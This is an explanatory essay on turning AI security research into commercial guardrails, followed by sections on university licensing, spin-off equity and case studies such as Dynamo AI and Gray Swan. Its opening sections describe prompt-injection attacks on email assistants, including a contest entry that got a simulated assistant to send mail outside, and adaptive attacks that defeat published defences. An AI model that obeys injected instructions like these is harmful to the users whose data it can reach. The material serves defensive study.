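# From AI security research to commercial safety tools: how the transfer works and what is lost

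## What AI security research produces and what the products do

AI security research is the study of how attackers can make AI systems leak data, produce harmful material or act against their users, and of how to prevent this. Universities and the research arms of AI developers publish this work as papers. Companies sell runtime tools for the same purpose. A runtime tool is software that inspects or restricts an AI system while the system is in use, and much of this software began as research. Researchers usually build a more modest research prototype, which they run on fixed test data to support a paper's claims. Technology transfer is the work of turning prototypes into products.

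### One hostile email

An office worker might use an email assistant built on a large language model (LLM), the type of system behind ChatGPT. The assistant can search the inbox, summarise messages and send mail. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, asks what would happen if a stranger sent an email telling the assistant to forward the whole mailbox to somebody else.

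For *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a public contest in which 839 people tried to make a simulated assistant follow instructions planted in an email. In one successful entry, "Nate" reminds a friend to send the word "confirmation" to an outside address, mentions "that cool tool" the friend has for the job, complains about the boss and promises pizza and beer. The assistant sent the email, even though the message contained no code and no order to ignore earlier instructions.

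Prompt injection means planting text in material that an AI system reads so that the system follows the attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that an LLM receives the developer's instructions and, for example, a stranger's email as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Nothing inside the LLM separates instructions from data. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, until programmers adopted a way of writing queries that keeps the two apart. David C doubts that LLMs will ever get an equivalent fix.

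In a jailbreak, by contrast, the attacker is the user. The office worker would be jailbreaking the assistant if they coaxed it into writing something its developer meant it to refuse, and no third party need be involved. The distinction matters to a buyer because the victims differ. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that jailbreaks mostly involve material harmful to the public, whereas prompt injection harms the user whose files or messages the system can reach.

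Whether a defence works depends on the attacker, so careful papers include a threat model, a statement of the attacker's assumed knowledge, goals and abilities. In the email contest, the attacker wanted the assistant to send one particular message. Contestants knew which defence was in use and how it worked, and they could retry without penalty. They did not know the assistant's standing instructions or the exact name of its email tool, and they could not see its replies. Other papers make different assumptions. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the attacker up to ten rounds of trial against the defended system. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (2025) assumes the attacker knows everything about the defence, including the model's internal parameters.

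That last paper also counts every instruction in untrusted text as malicious. This simplifies scoring, but real colleagues routinely email each other legitimate instructions. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) notes that untrusted sources may also hold information the task needs, so a tool that excludes them entirely can do the task worse.

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. In an email assistant, for example, a defence called Spotlighting wraps each incoming email in special markers and tells the model to ignore any commands between them. Nasr and colleagues measured attack success rates as low as 1% for Spotlighting and a similar defence against the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents. When they used a search program that rewrote its attacks in response to the defence, the rate rose above 95% for both. They tested 12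 published defences in all, and the success rate exceeded 90% for most of them.

### Three kinds of tool

A classifier, a second model trained on examples of attacks and harmless messages, scores the incoming email, and the tool blocks the email if the score passes a threshold. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells such a guardrail, a runtime tool that checks a model's inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the service checks the user's input first, then the model's response, and substitutes a preset message if either fails. Classmethod, a cloud consultancy, describes a version that returns separate scores between 0 and 1 for jailbreaks and prompt injection.

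Someone has to choose the threshold. A stricter one catches more attacks but also raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless items wrongly flagged. Abdelnabi and colleagues tuned the classifiers in their contest to keep that rate below 5% on test messages, and found that text classifiers caught only 60–68% of attacks. This may be because ordinary emails, like Nate's, can resemble attacks. An LLM instructed to act as a judge caught 99.4%, and attackers needed five to six times as many attempts to get past it as they did for the text classifiers.

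A rule engine checks what the assistant is about to do, regardless of how the email is worded. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a product of this type, which sits between an agent and its tools and compares each request with written policies before the tool runs. The customer can draft a policy in ordinary English, and the service converts it into Cedar, a formal policy language. For the email assistant, a rule might allow outgoing mail only to addresses inside the company. Nate's request would fail, however friendly its wording. But a rule engine cannot determine why the assistant is sending an email, so this rule would not stop an attacker who only needs the assistant to email the wrong colleague.

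The third option is to design the whole system to limit the influence of untrusted data. Microsoft's FIDES does this with information-flow control, which Microsoft's *Information-flow control* summarizes in three steps. The software labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. It applies those labels to anything derived from the data. Before any tool runs, it checks the labels against a policy and allows the action, blocks it or asks the user.

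In Microsoft's example, which involves no attacker, Alex's inbox holds a preview of the quarterly sales from Priya and a question about them from Marco, who isn't yet allowed to see the figures. A reply that draws on both emails may go only to people entitled to read both, which is the set intersection {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The assistant therefore cannot send the reply to Marco on its own authority. The same logic applies to a hostile email, except that the relevant label is "untrusted", and the block works even if nobody recognises the attack.

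The drawback of FIDES is its caution. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announced it to developers, concedes that one untrusted item taints the rest of the run unless the developer explicitly drops it. It also warns that data from a tool the developer forgot to label counts as trusted. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, is another defence by design, and Willison welcomed it as a break from two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

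### What a paper delivers and what a customer buys

FIDES has gone from a research paper to a tool for developers. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal model of agent planners, describes which security properties the method can enforce, classifies tasks to help weigh security against utility (the share of legitimate tasks the system still completes), and evaluates a prototype. In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as a module in its Agent Framework, labelled "experimental", with configuration settings, a guide, two sample programs and a list of known limitations. The module is well beyond a prototype, but it is still not something a hospital or bank would buy with a support contract.

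The AWS guardrail is further along, with a set price and ongoing maintenance. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) lists content filters at $0.15 per 1,000 text units, the company's billing measure. AWS periodically replaces the underlying models to deal with new attacks. Customers don't have to do anything for these updates, although AWS recommends that they keep testing. A paper's claim is tied to one version of a prototype, one benchmark and one date. A maintained service can keep up with attackers, but its customers lose the fixed version to which a published score could refer, so a test from the spring may describe a model that AWS has since replaced.

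### Four routes to market

Researchers can found a spin-off, a company that commercialises university work, usually under licence from the university. A larger firm can then acquire the spin-off, as the security vendor Snyk did with Invariant Labs, which came from ETH Zurich. An AI developer can also deploy its own research, sometimes by training the model itself rather than building a separate tool. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a test in which an injected instruction often tricked the undefended Gemini 2.0 into giving away a passport number. Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained on such attacks, warned the user instead.

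The remaining route is to sell a product built on a model someone else has published, as Workado did with its detector of AI-written text. Detectors themselves are commonly built by retraining published language models. Of the four injection detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested, three are retrained versions of BERT, an older language model from Google. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary.

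The transfer routes differ in whether the researchers move with the technology. At a spin-off or inside an AI developer, the people who know where the prototype fails often build the product too. A firm that downloads a published model gets only the parameters and whatever the researchers wrote down.

### Counting attacks and defences

All four routes depend on defensive research, and Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that the field produces too little of it. Zhang took 16 systematisation-of-knowledge papers, which are surveys that organise the literature of a fairly mature area, and sorted the papers they cite into attack and defence. Attack papers mainly found, demonstrated, improved or evaluated ways of exploiting a weakness. Defence papers mainly offered ways to prevent, detect or mitigate such weaknesses, or to certify a system against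 them. Zhang classified each paper by its title and the survey's description of it, and checked the abstract if doubt remained. Zhang classified papers that did both by their main contribution, and left out benchmarks, datasets, surveys and anything else that fitted neither group.

After duplicates were removed, 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers remained, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Security venues published 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers (2.10 to 1), a much wider gap than at AI venues, which published 332 and 297. Among the AI venues, the big machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each had slightly more defence papers than attack papers, while the computer-vision conference CVPR had more than four attack papers for every defence paper.

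Zhang's explanation is that attack and defence papers are held to different standards. An attack succeeds if it breaks one model once, under conditions the authors chose. Reviewers expect a defence to work on many models and against attackers who adapt, while keeping the system useful. This explanation is plausible and fits the contrast between venues, but counting papers cannot establish it.

The overall ratio of attack papers to defence papers also depends heavily on which surveys are included. One survey, of black-box attacks, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. Another, on certified robustness (proofs that a classifier's answer cannot change when its input changes by less than a stated amount), cites 162 defence papers and 19 attack papers. Adding up the per-survey figures in Zhang's appendix, duplicates included, gives 1.40 attack papers per defence paper. The ratio falls to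 1.10 without the black-box survey and rises to 1.92 without the certification survey, so attack papers outnumber defence papers in each case. The one survey about jailbreak guardrails, the closest of the 16 to the products on sale, cites 58 defence papers and 35 attack papers.

Citation counts have other limitations, several of which Zhang acknowledges. They lag behind new work, depend on what survey authors chose to cite, miss whatever companies build and never publish, and give a broken defence the same weight as a sound one. A newer count in a narrower area, AI systems that carry out research online, gives a similar result to Zhang's. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that only 5 of 34 works were mainly about proposing a defence. Of the 14 that evaluated defences, almost none tried attacks tailored to those defences.

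### Is the shortage one of defences or of translation?

Zhang discusses the objection that the field may already have plenty of defences but lack people to turn them into working protection. Defences often go unused because they slow a system down, cost money or require new hardware, and more papers would not change that. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier version of this complaint from a 2022 workshop, where one participant said that adding a machine-learning model to a product takes two lines of code, whereas adding defences "can take hundreds".

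The best numbers for this view come from Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, who compared 59 papers with 21 agent systems in production as of April 2026. They sorted the mechanisms in which a user's intent plays a part:

| Mechanism | Papers | Systems using it (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what the agent may reach | 4 | 16 |
| User approval before an action | 5 | 15 |
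| Written policies | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labels on data | 8 | 0 |
| Automatic checks against the user's original request | 5 | 0 |

One design in their survey, RTBAS, asks for approval only when an action looks risky. In controlled experiments it prevented every targeted attack with a 2% loss of utility, but no production system had adopted it.

Wang and colleagues worked from public documentation, so their zeros do not account for undisclosed internals. Within weeks of their count, Microsoft released FIDES, an experimental system built on trust labels. Wang and colleagues take the zeros as a sign that companies have learned to rely on human judgement, even though they think current approval prompts wear users down until they click "OK" to everything. Microsoft recognises the same fatigue but concludes that labels should take over most of the decisions.

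Zhang accepts much of the objection, agreeing that the bottleneck in some areas may well be engineering and maintenance, and so widens the paper's demand from more defence research to more "defensive capacity". But Zhang replies that translation alone leaves the knowledge in private hands. If a defence exists only as one company's internal practice, outsiders cannot examine it and other researchers cannot build on it. Zhang does not propose a specific remedy.

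The argument that existing defences mainly need translating into products assumes that they are worth translating. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero, and a company that had faithfully built one of them into a product would have shipped its weakness too. The argument is strong for designs like RTBAS and FIDES, but a classifier or prompting trick tested only on a fixed list of old attacks still needs more research.

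## Taking research out of the university: ownership, licences and equity

Suppose a doctoral student and a professor at ETH Zurich, the Swiss federal university that Invariant Labs came out of, have built a prototype that stops hostile emails from hijacking an AI assistant. They have published a paper on it and now want to start a company. Before they can sell anything, they have to find out who owns the work, get the right to use it, agree on a price with the university and decide whether to keep their university jobs. These arrangements determine who may develop the defence further, who profits from it and, in some cases, how much of the later work outsiders will see.

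### Who owns the prototype

Ownership in Switzerland depends mostly on employment. Under Article 36 of the Swiss Confederation's *Federal Act of 4 October 1991 on the Federal Institutes of Technology* (1991), inventions that employees make as part of their official duties belong to the institution. The article exempts copyright, but the institution still gets the exclusive right to use software employees write on the job. In return, the employees have a right to an adequate share of the profits.

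The professor and, usually, the doctoral student are employees. A master's student who wrote part of the prototype for a thesis may not be, in which case the article does not give ETH any rights in that student's code. An investor's lawyers will want to know about this. *OSS at ETH Zurich* (Wang, 2025), a presentation on the university's open-source rules, gives a checklist for groups that want to release software. The steps include having authors who aren't employees assign their copyright to ETH, clearing any third-party rights, and complying with the licences of the code and data the group built on. Licence compliance matters most for detectors built on somebody else's model.

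Other universities have different rules on who owns research software. Wang puts the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) at one end of a scale and TU Delft, in the Netherlands, at the other. MIT owns the copyright in its researchers' software, which gives it more control and less legal risk but creates more administrative work. At Delft, researchers hold the copyright, decide whether to release the code and do the legal checks themselves. ETH is in between, because it treats itself as the effective owner but lets its researchers publish their software as open source if they meet its conditions.

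Copyright covers code as soon as someone writes it, but it doesn't cover the method, so a rival can read the paper and write its own version. A patent on the method could stop the rival, but in Europe an inventor generally has to apply before publishing. The two founders in the example have already published. Unless they filed first, they can take mostly code from the university, along with their own knowledge of where it fails.

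### Telling the transfer office

Founders next have to deal with the technology transfer office, which licenses the university's inventions and negotiates on its behalf. ETH Zurich's office is called ETH transfer. The university's *Terms of use* for its online repository required researchers to register software with ETH transfer before publishing it there, which gave the office a chance to identify software worth licensing before it was public.

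Under Wang's checklist, the authors decide whether to seek an open-source release, and the head of the research group has to approve it. The authors should consider the project's goals and any commercial plans. A permissive open-source licence lets anyone, including a competitor, build the published version into a product. The founders could still sell later versions, or offer the same code under both an open licence and a paid one. Keeping the code closed protects the company better, but it stops other researchers from running the defence and trying to break it.

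Under the University of Oxford's *Spinout Equity Policy*, a new company can license the university's intellectual property on standard terms only if the academics declared that property when they founded the company. Anything they forgot or withheld requires a separate commercial negotiation, so founders have a reason to disclose everything early. But when software has grown over several years in a shared code repository, it may be hard to say at the outset exactly what the company will need.

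### Licence or assignment

Once the university knows what it owns, it can pass the technology on in three ways described in the *German Spin-Off Framework* (2026), a guide that ESMT DEEP, an institute at a Berlin business school, drew up with transfer offices, investors and founders. Under a licence, the university keeps ownership and the company gets the right to use the technology, usually exclusively within a defined field. Under an assignment, the company becomes the owner. The parties can also start with a licence and transfer ownership later, for instance when someone buys the company.

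Licensing is the worldwide norm. It appeals to universities because the research doesn't automatically disappear if the company fails or changes direction. Investors mostly look ahead to the sale of the company, so they will resist licence terms that could put off a buyer or lower the price. A clause requiring the university's consent to any change of owner could do both.

*Navigating University Licenses and Industry Collaborations as a Swiss Biotech Startup* (2025), a guide by the law firm VISCHER, lists what the price of a licence can include: equity, royalties (a share of the company's sales), sublicence fees (a share of what the company earns by licensing the technology to others), repayment of patent costs, annual fees and payments at development milestones. The firm advises founders to negotiate these terms as a package and warns that a slightly better deal may not be worth months of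 argument.

Until recently, ETH founders had little information about what licence terms to expect. The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Cross-sectional audit of secondary occupations with a focus on conflicts of interest* (2023) covered ETH Zurich, its sister university EPFL and four federal research institutes. In every case the auditors examined, the founders and the institution had negotiated the licence terms. The founders called the terms fair but wanted more transparency, and some at ETH complained that contracts with ETH transfer took a long time. The audit office recommended a clearer system but acknowledged that the range of technologies and markets ruled out a simple one.

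ETH's new rules, dated 10 July 2025, are the university's first dedicated policy on equity and licensing, according to Bär & Karrer (2025), the law firm that advised ETH. ETH now takes a flat 2% stake in a spin-off, and founders who need a patent pay for the licence on top of that. They can choose an express licence with standard terms, which offers a menu of trade-offs between equity, royalties and sublicence fees. A team can give up more equity to pay less later, or keep more of its shares and pay more.

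The express licence covers only patents that ETH owns outright. It excludes patents shared with another university or a company, and it excludes software, for which founders usually still have to negotiate a licence. The email defence in the example consists of published ideas and unpatented code, so its inventors would get the predictable 2% but not the quick licence. Many AI security spin-offs are likely to be in the same position. Oxford's standard licence is broader because the university offers it for all of its intellectual property that a company licenses at the start.

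### What the university takes

Oxford usually takes a 20% stake, and the founding team shares the other 80% with any outsiders who join at the start, such as a chief executive. The university takes only 10% of a "software spinout", which must need nothing from Oxford except code, sell only software or consulting that uses that code, operate with little regulation, and involve no patented or patentable university property. A team that patents its detection method could therefore double the university's stake. For companies founded only by students, Oxford takes 10% if they use its intellectual property and nothing if they don't.

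Cambridge Enterprise, the university's commercial arm, offers founders a *Fast track equity option* in which Cambridge's stake depends on the type of technology. The stake is 5% for unpatented technology outside medicine and the life sciences, 10% if there is a patent, and up to 20% for patented therapies. Founders can choose to negotiate individually instead. Royalties and other payments are discussed separately in either case.

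| University | Stake in an AI security company with code only | Stake if it also needs a university patent |
|---|---|---|
| ETH Zurich | 2% | 2%, plus any equity chosen from the express licence menu |
| Cambridge Enterprise | 5% | 10% |
| University of Oxford | 10%, if it meets the software conditions | 20% |

Under Cambridge's rules, founders sometimes don't need a licence for unpatented software. If they still give up a 5% stake, Cambridge Enterprise confirms that the university has no claim over their rights and recognises the company as a Cambridge spin-out. That confirmation is useful when an investor or buyer examines the company's legal position. Oxford, by contrast, gives its spin-outs and their investors no assurance about the intellectual property they use, and makes the companies responsible for working out which licences they need.

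The German framework is looser, offering "landing zones", or reference points for negotiation, that the parties can depart from. Its main financial advice is to delay payments, because a young company that spends its first investment on licence fees and old patent bills has less left for its product. German research organisations can't simply waive their share, since they are mostly publicly funded and must obey state-aid and budget law. More than thirty organisations, including transfer offices and venture capital firms, have endorsed the framework, but this first version dates from June 2026 and has not yet been shown to speed anything up.

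### How much a stake is worth in the end

A percentage stake agreed at the start shrinks as the company raises money. In each funding round the company issues new shares to investors, which reduces the percentage that existing shareholders own, an effect called dilution. If the company sells 20% of itself in a round, existing shareholders keep 80% of their previous percentage. After three such rounds they have 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 of their original percentage, or just over half.

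The table applies this to three university stakes. ETH's is 2%. The other two are averages over a decade, 10% at Cambridge and 22.8% across the UK, which Cambridge Enterprise quotes from Royal Academy of Engineering data. The table assumes that a buyer then pays 100 million for the company, in any currency.

| Stake at founding | Stake after three rounds | University's share of the sale |
|---|---|---|
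| 2% | 1.0% | 1.0 million |
| 10% | 5.1% | 5.1 million |
| 22.8% | 11.7% | 11.7 million |

The investors own 48.8% in all three cases, so any increase in the university's final stake comes entirely out of the founders' share. Founders who gave the university 2% end up with 50.2% between them, compared with 39.5% for those who gave it 22.8%, a difference worth about 10.6 million at the sale. The difference also matters much earlier, because investors want founders to own enough to stay motivated through several funding rounds.

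Some universities ask for protection against dilution, which would keep their percentage fixed. If the university in the middle row had this protection through all three rounds, it would receive 10 million instead of 5.1 million, and the extra 4.9 million would come from the other shareholders. Oxford rules this out for its own stake. Cambridge Enterprise normally accepts dilution too, but will discuss a protected stake with a cap.

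The sale of a real company is more complicated than the table. Companies usually set aside shares for employees, which dilutes everyone further, and investors often have the right to get their money back before anyone else is paid. Royalties can also outweigh a small stake, so a founder who compares two universities by equity alone could easily choose the more expensive one. The German framework gives examples with royalties of about 1% and about 5%. On revenue of 10 million a year, a 5% royalty would bring the university 500,000 a year, so in about two years it would earn as much as ETH's 2% stake yields in the table.

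### Rights to research that nobody has done yet

The terms described so far mostly concern work that exists when the company begins. Press reports say that Mindgard, a spin-off from Lancaster University in England that sells security testing for AI systems, will own the intellectual property of 18 further doctoral researchers at the university.

The company gets a supply of new attacks and defences for a fraction of what it would cost to employ 18 researchers. AI security methods age quickly, so a licence for a single prototype could lose most of its value within a couple of years. The university gets a direct route to paying customers, and perhaps a more valuable spin-off. Doctoral researchers may get realistic problems, data and a possible employer. They also give up rights to their inventions, which British students who aren't employees generally own until they sign them away. Whether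 the arrangement is fair to them depends on details that aren't public, such as whether they chose it freely and share in the proceeds.

The effect on publication could go either way. Owning an invention doesn't in itself give a company the right to block a paper, and a young security company benefits from the publicity of a striking result. But if Mindgard wants a patent, it has to apply before the paper appears, and if it would rather keep a technique secret, it has a reason to prefer no paper at all. Another possibility, which Wang lists among the options for research contracts between ETH and companies, is to publish the research openly and keep the software proprietary. Readers would then learn what the method achieved in the published tests but couldn't easily repeat them. This is close to the private knowledge that Zhang worried about, except that it would begin inside a university.

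I would not assume the worst from a headline number.

Lancaster could have kept an explicit right for its students to publish after a short delay, as many universities do in contracts with industry. A prospective doctoral student should ask to see that clause and ask how long the delay can last.

### Founders who keep their university posts

Most academic founders still have their university jobs when they register the company. Oxford staff can spend 30 days a year on consultancy and other paid outside work. They can also take sabbatical leave, change their duties, go part-time permanently, or have the company pay for up to a year's release from some or all of their university work. At ETH, founders who stay on need permission for the outside job, and often a contract with fewer hours. The founders whom the Swiss auditors interviewed highly valued being able to stay on, because it gave them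 a secure income while the company had none.

Investors are less keen on the arrangement. The German framework reserves founders' shares for people who commit to running the company, typically full-time. A professor who only advises should get a different reward linked to success, such as virtual shares. Otherwise investors see "dead equity", shares whose owner no longer contributes, and may decline to invest.

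The Swiss Federal Audit Office reached a similar view after analysing 14 university spin-offs, in some of which professors or research staff held shares. Their investment helps at the start, but it may later compromise their independence and keep the company under the influence of the laboratory it was supposed to leave. At the time of the audit, ETH limited a single professor to 20% of the shares and several professors together to 30%. Two of the research institutes had a 20% limit for staff without an operational role, while EPFL and the other two institutes had no limit. The auditors recommended a common rule, and the ETH Board, which oversees all six institutions, agreed to work on one.

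### Conflicts of interest

ETH's rules distinguish conflicts of commitment, where outside work takes too much of someone's time or energy, from conflicts of interest, where it gives them a reason to favour something other than the university's interests. For example, a professor involved in a company might assign a doctoral student to a problem because the company needs it solved, or have the laboratory buy the company's product. EPFL has a separate procedure for such purchases.

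Universities can manage only the conflicts of interest they know about. In June 2022, 82 of ETH's 568 professors had a declared outside occupation, compared with 216 of EPFL's 350. EPFL's rate was about four times as high, and differences in reporting probably explain at least part of the gap. ETH had introduced its electronic reporting system only that spring, and the auditors found that it lacked adequate checks that declarations were complete. EPFL's professors reported once a year, after the fact, and the university had no central record of other staff's outside occupations.

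The Swiss Federal Audit Office compared staff lists with the commercial register to look for undeclared work. At ETH it found six possible cases, of which five needed no action and one was an employee who had forgotten to report. Three possible cases at EPFL also turned out to be harmless, but in an interview with one start-up the auditors learned of two EPFL employees who each spent half their time there and hadn't declared it. The audit office found no one who had put private interests above the institution's, but it judged EPFL's controls too weak to prevent or detect such a case. Both universities accepted the recommendations. ETH pointed to its yearly confirmations by professors and email reminders to all staff, and EPFL said the timing of its new system would depend on priorities and resources.

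These findings are only partly reassuring. A commercial register lists a company's directors, but not its paid advisers and often not its shareholders. The audit examined financial and reputational damage to the institutions, but not whether founders' papers favoured their own products over competing ones, which is what a customer for an AI security tool would most like to know.

Some conflicts of interest are outside the university's control. Gray Swan, which sells security testing and protection for AI systems, came out of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Zico Kolter, a professor there and one of the company's founders, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and later became chair of its safety and security committee. OpenAI and its rivals are potential customers of Gray Swan. OpenAI said it appointed Kolter for his expertise in AI safety, and it would be hard to find directors who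 know the subject well and have no ties to the industry. The usual remedy is to disclose the tie and keep the director out of any decision that affects the other company, though outsiders can rarely see whether the director was kept out.

Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to Gray Swan, dealt with a conflict of interest by agreeing to give up his shares in the company. He directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models. Critics objected that the bill's auditing requirements could create business for Gray Swan. In July 2024 Hendrycks announced that he would divest and continue as an unpaid adviser, saying that he did the work on principle and in the public interest. Divestment removes the direct financial motive, but not the loyalty someone may feel to a company they helped start, and it is not much use to a founder who intends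 to run the company.

### What a spin-off label certifies

Universities let approved companies use their name, which can help the companies attract customers and investors. The University of Zurich's *Apply for the UZH Startup Label* promises founders more credibility with both groups. The Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI), a Swiss federal research centre, owns the trademark "PSI Spin-Off" and describes it as useful with investors and first customers (PSI, 2025). Renkes (2023) calls the ETH name a quality label in *Von der Ideenschmiede zum Einhorn*, an article on ETH's spin-offs.

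Since 2025, ETH Zurich has awarded two labels to new companies (*ETH Zurich sees record number of new companies*, 2026). An "ETH Spin-off" has a business based on ETH research findings, while an "ETH Start-up" uses knowledge its founders gained while studying or working there but doesn't rely on those findings. In 2025 the university recognised 24 spin-offs and 22 start-ups. Some of the start-ups would have counted as spin-offs under the old rules, so an older company's spin-off label is weaker evidence that its product came from ETH research. Even a company that meets the new spin-off definition may have no licence from ETH, because not all spin-offs use intellectual property that the university protects.

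The label therefore gives customers some information about a company's origins. ETH does not award it for stopping attacks, and a company can keep selling under the label after it has replaced the original method or the original authors have left. A hospital considering the email defence would learn more by asking which paper the product builds on, whether the company has the rights to the paper's code, and which of its authors still work on the product.

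## How much of the founding research ends up in the product

Dynamo AI, Robust Intelligence, Gray Swan and Virtue AI all grew out of well-known academic research, and all four ended up selling guardrails. None of those guardrails looks much like what the founders' best-known papers describe, so a hospital that asks which paper a security product builds on may not get a useful answer.

### Dynamo AI

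Dynamo AI began as the last chapter of Vaikkunth Mugunthan's doctoral thesis at MIT, according to *Dynamo AI*, a case study by the university's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. Mugunthan launched the company in 2021 to sell tools for federated learning, which lets several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data.

*PrivacyFL* (Mugunthan, Peraire-Bueno and Kagal, 2020) uses hospitals as an example to explain federated learning. Each hospital trains a model on its own patients' data and sends only the model's weights, the numbers it has learned, to a central server. The server averages the weights and sends the result back to the hospitals. They repeat this until the model stops improving.

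Weights can still reveal something about the patients, so the hospitals need further protection. One technique, secure multiparty computation, disguises each contribution so that the others learn only the total. But hospitals can collude to work out another's contribution. If three hospitals contribute 4, 6 and 11, the total is 21, and the first two can subtract their combined 10 to find the third's 11. Differential privacy counters this by adding random noise to each contribution, so that the subtraction gives only a rough answer. The noise usually makes the model less accurate.

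PrivacyFL is a simulator that lets organisations estimate accuracy, privacy and delays before they set up a real network. Mugunthan and colleagues tested it with logistic regression, a simple statistical model. They assumed "honest-but-curious" participants, who follow the rules but try to work out each other's data, and left participants who break the rules for future work.

The company, then called DynamoFL, first offered a "plug and play" tool for federated learning. In late 2023 and early 2024, it switched to a broader set of products for testing, fixing and guarding AI systems. Federated learning remained for a while as an option in DynamoEnhance, the product for fixing problems. By mid-2026, Dynamo AI advertised only DynamoEval, for testing, and DynamoGuard, for guardrails, on its home page, which no longer mentioned federated learning.

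According to Dynamo AI's documentation, a customer's compliance team sets up DynamoGuard by writing a policy in ordinary language. A proprietary technique called Automatic Policy Optimization then generates borderline examples, which staff can review and correct. Dynamo AI's software trains a small model on these examples to check the inputs and outputs of the customer's LLM. This process has little in common with averaging weights across hospitals, and the attacker is also different, because a jailbreaker doesn't follow the rules. Some of the older privacy work could still be part of the technique, whose details are private, but nothing in the documentation suggests that it is.

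### Robust Intelligence

Yaron Singer was a Harvard professor when he founded Robust Intelligence with Kojin Oshiba, a student from his graduate seminar. Most public information about the company's early years comes from Warner's *A Robust Safeguard for Generative AI*, a profile published by Sequoia Capital, the company's first investor. Singer had noticed that software often treats a model's predictions as facts. A navigation program, for example, uses predicted travel times to find the fastest route, so it picks the wrong route if the predictions are wrong.

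At Harvard, Singer studied how attackers could cause such errors on purpose. In *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, Perdomo and Singer (2019) considered a defender who switches randomly between several classifiers to make an attack harder. They looked for the input distortion, or the random mix of distortions, that minimizes the highest accuracy among the classifiers.

Suppose two classifiers are perfect except that distortion A always fools the first and distortion B always fools the second. If the attacker always uses A, the defender can use the second classifier and always be right. If the attacker tosses a coin between A and B, the defender will be right only half the time, whichever classifier it uses. Perdomo and Singer worked on finding randomized attacks of this kind that are provably optimal.

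The company's first product was an "AI firewall", which was still a mock-up made in a design program when the company sold it to the travel company Expedia in September 2020. Expedia's head of data science wanted it for quality assurance, perhaps even more than for security, because many of his researchers were weak programmers and he hoped it would find faults in their models. The firewall had to check predictions, such as whether a customer would book a room, and test the models for vulnerabilities. Seven of the company's twelve employees left three months before the delivery date, but the remaining five delivered on time.

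In January 2023, a large prospective client told Singer that its chief executive had come back from Davos talking about LLMs and doubted that the firewall was still relevant. Other customers stopped spending on older kinds of AI. Oshiba and two engineers set out to build a prototype firewall for LLMs in six weeks, and within six months the whole company was working on LLM guardrails. Singer accepted a $400 million offer from Cisco in summer 2024.

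Warner doesn't describe the algorithms in either firewall. The Harvard research and the products both aim to find the inputs that make a model fail, and Singer and Oshiba clearly brought experience of that. It is unknown whether they also brought any particular Harvard algorithm. An attack designed for a set of classifiers would need substantial changes to work on a system that writes text.

### Gray Swan

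Gray Swan is a slightly different case, because the company and its best-known defence developed at the same time. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way of training a model to disrupt its own harmful output. Nine of the paper's ten authors listed Gray Swan as an affiliation, several of them alongside Carnegie Mellon University or the Center for AI Safety.

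As an LLM writes, it produces internal representations, which are long lists of numbers that encode what it is working on. Attackers can keep devising new jailbreaks, but Zou and colleagues reasoned that a harmful answer depends on similar representations whichever jailbreak is used. A defence that disrupts those representations would therefore not have to recognise the attack.

Their training method uses two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, and the other contains ordinary conversations and appropriate refusals. The researchers keep a frozen copy of the original model and train a second copy against it:

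- On harmful text, the training pushes the new representation away from the original one. It measures their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, and stops pushing at 0.
- On harmless text, the training penalises any distance between the new representation and the original one, so that the model keeps its abilities.

At step *t* of *T*, the harmful-text penalty has weight α(1 − *t*/2*T*) and the harmless-text penalty has weight α*t*/2*T*, where α is a constant. Training therefore starts with only the harmful-text penalty and ends with both weights at α/2.

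Zou and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, under nine kinds of attack and with no attack. On average, the original model complied with 38.1% of harmful requests and the retrained one with 3.8%. Retraining barely changed the model's score on a standard conversation test, which went from 8.05 to 8.00. Cygnet, a version of Llama the team built by combining circuit breakers with other methods of controlling representations, complied with 0.8% on average. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024), an outside retest, argued that the claimed robustness may be overestimated.

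Zou and colleagues presented circuit breakers as an alternative to filtering inputs and outputs, which they called "cumbersome, resource-intensive" and often still vulnerable. In 2026, Gray Swan's main defensive product, Cygnal, is a filter. *Runtime Defense That Evolves as Fast as the Threats*, the company's page on Cygnal, describes how it sits between users and a model, and between an agent and its tools, and classifies prompts, responses and tool calls. The page doesn't mention circuit breakers.

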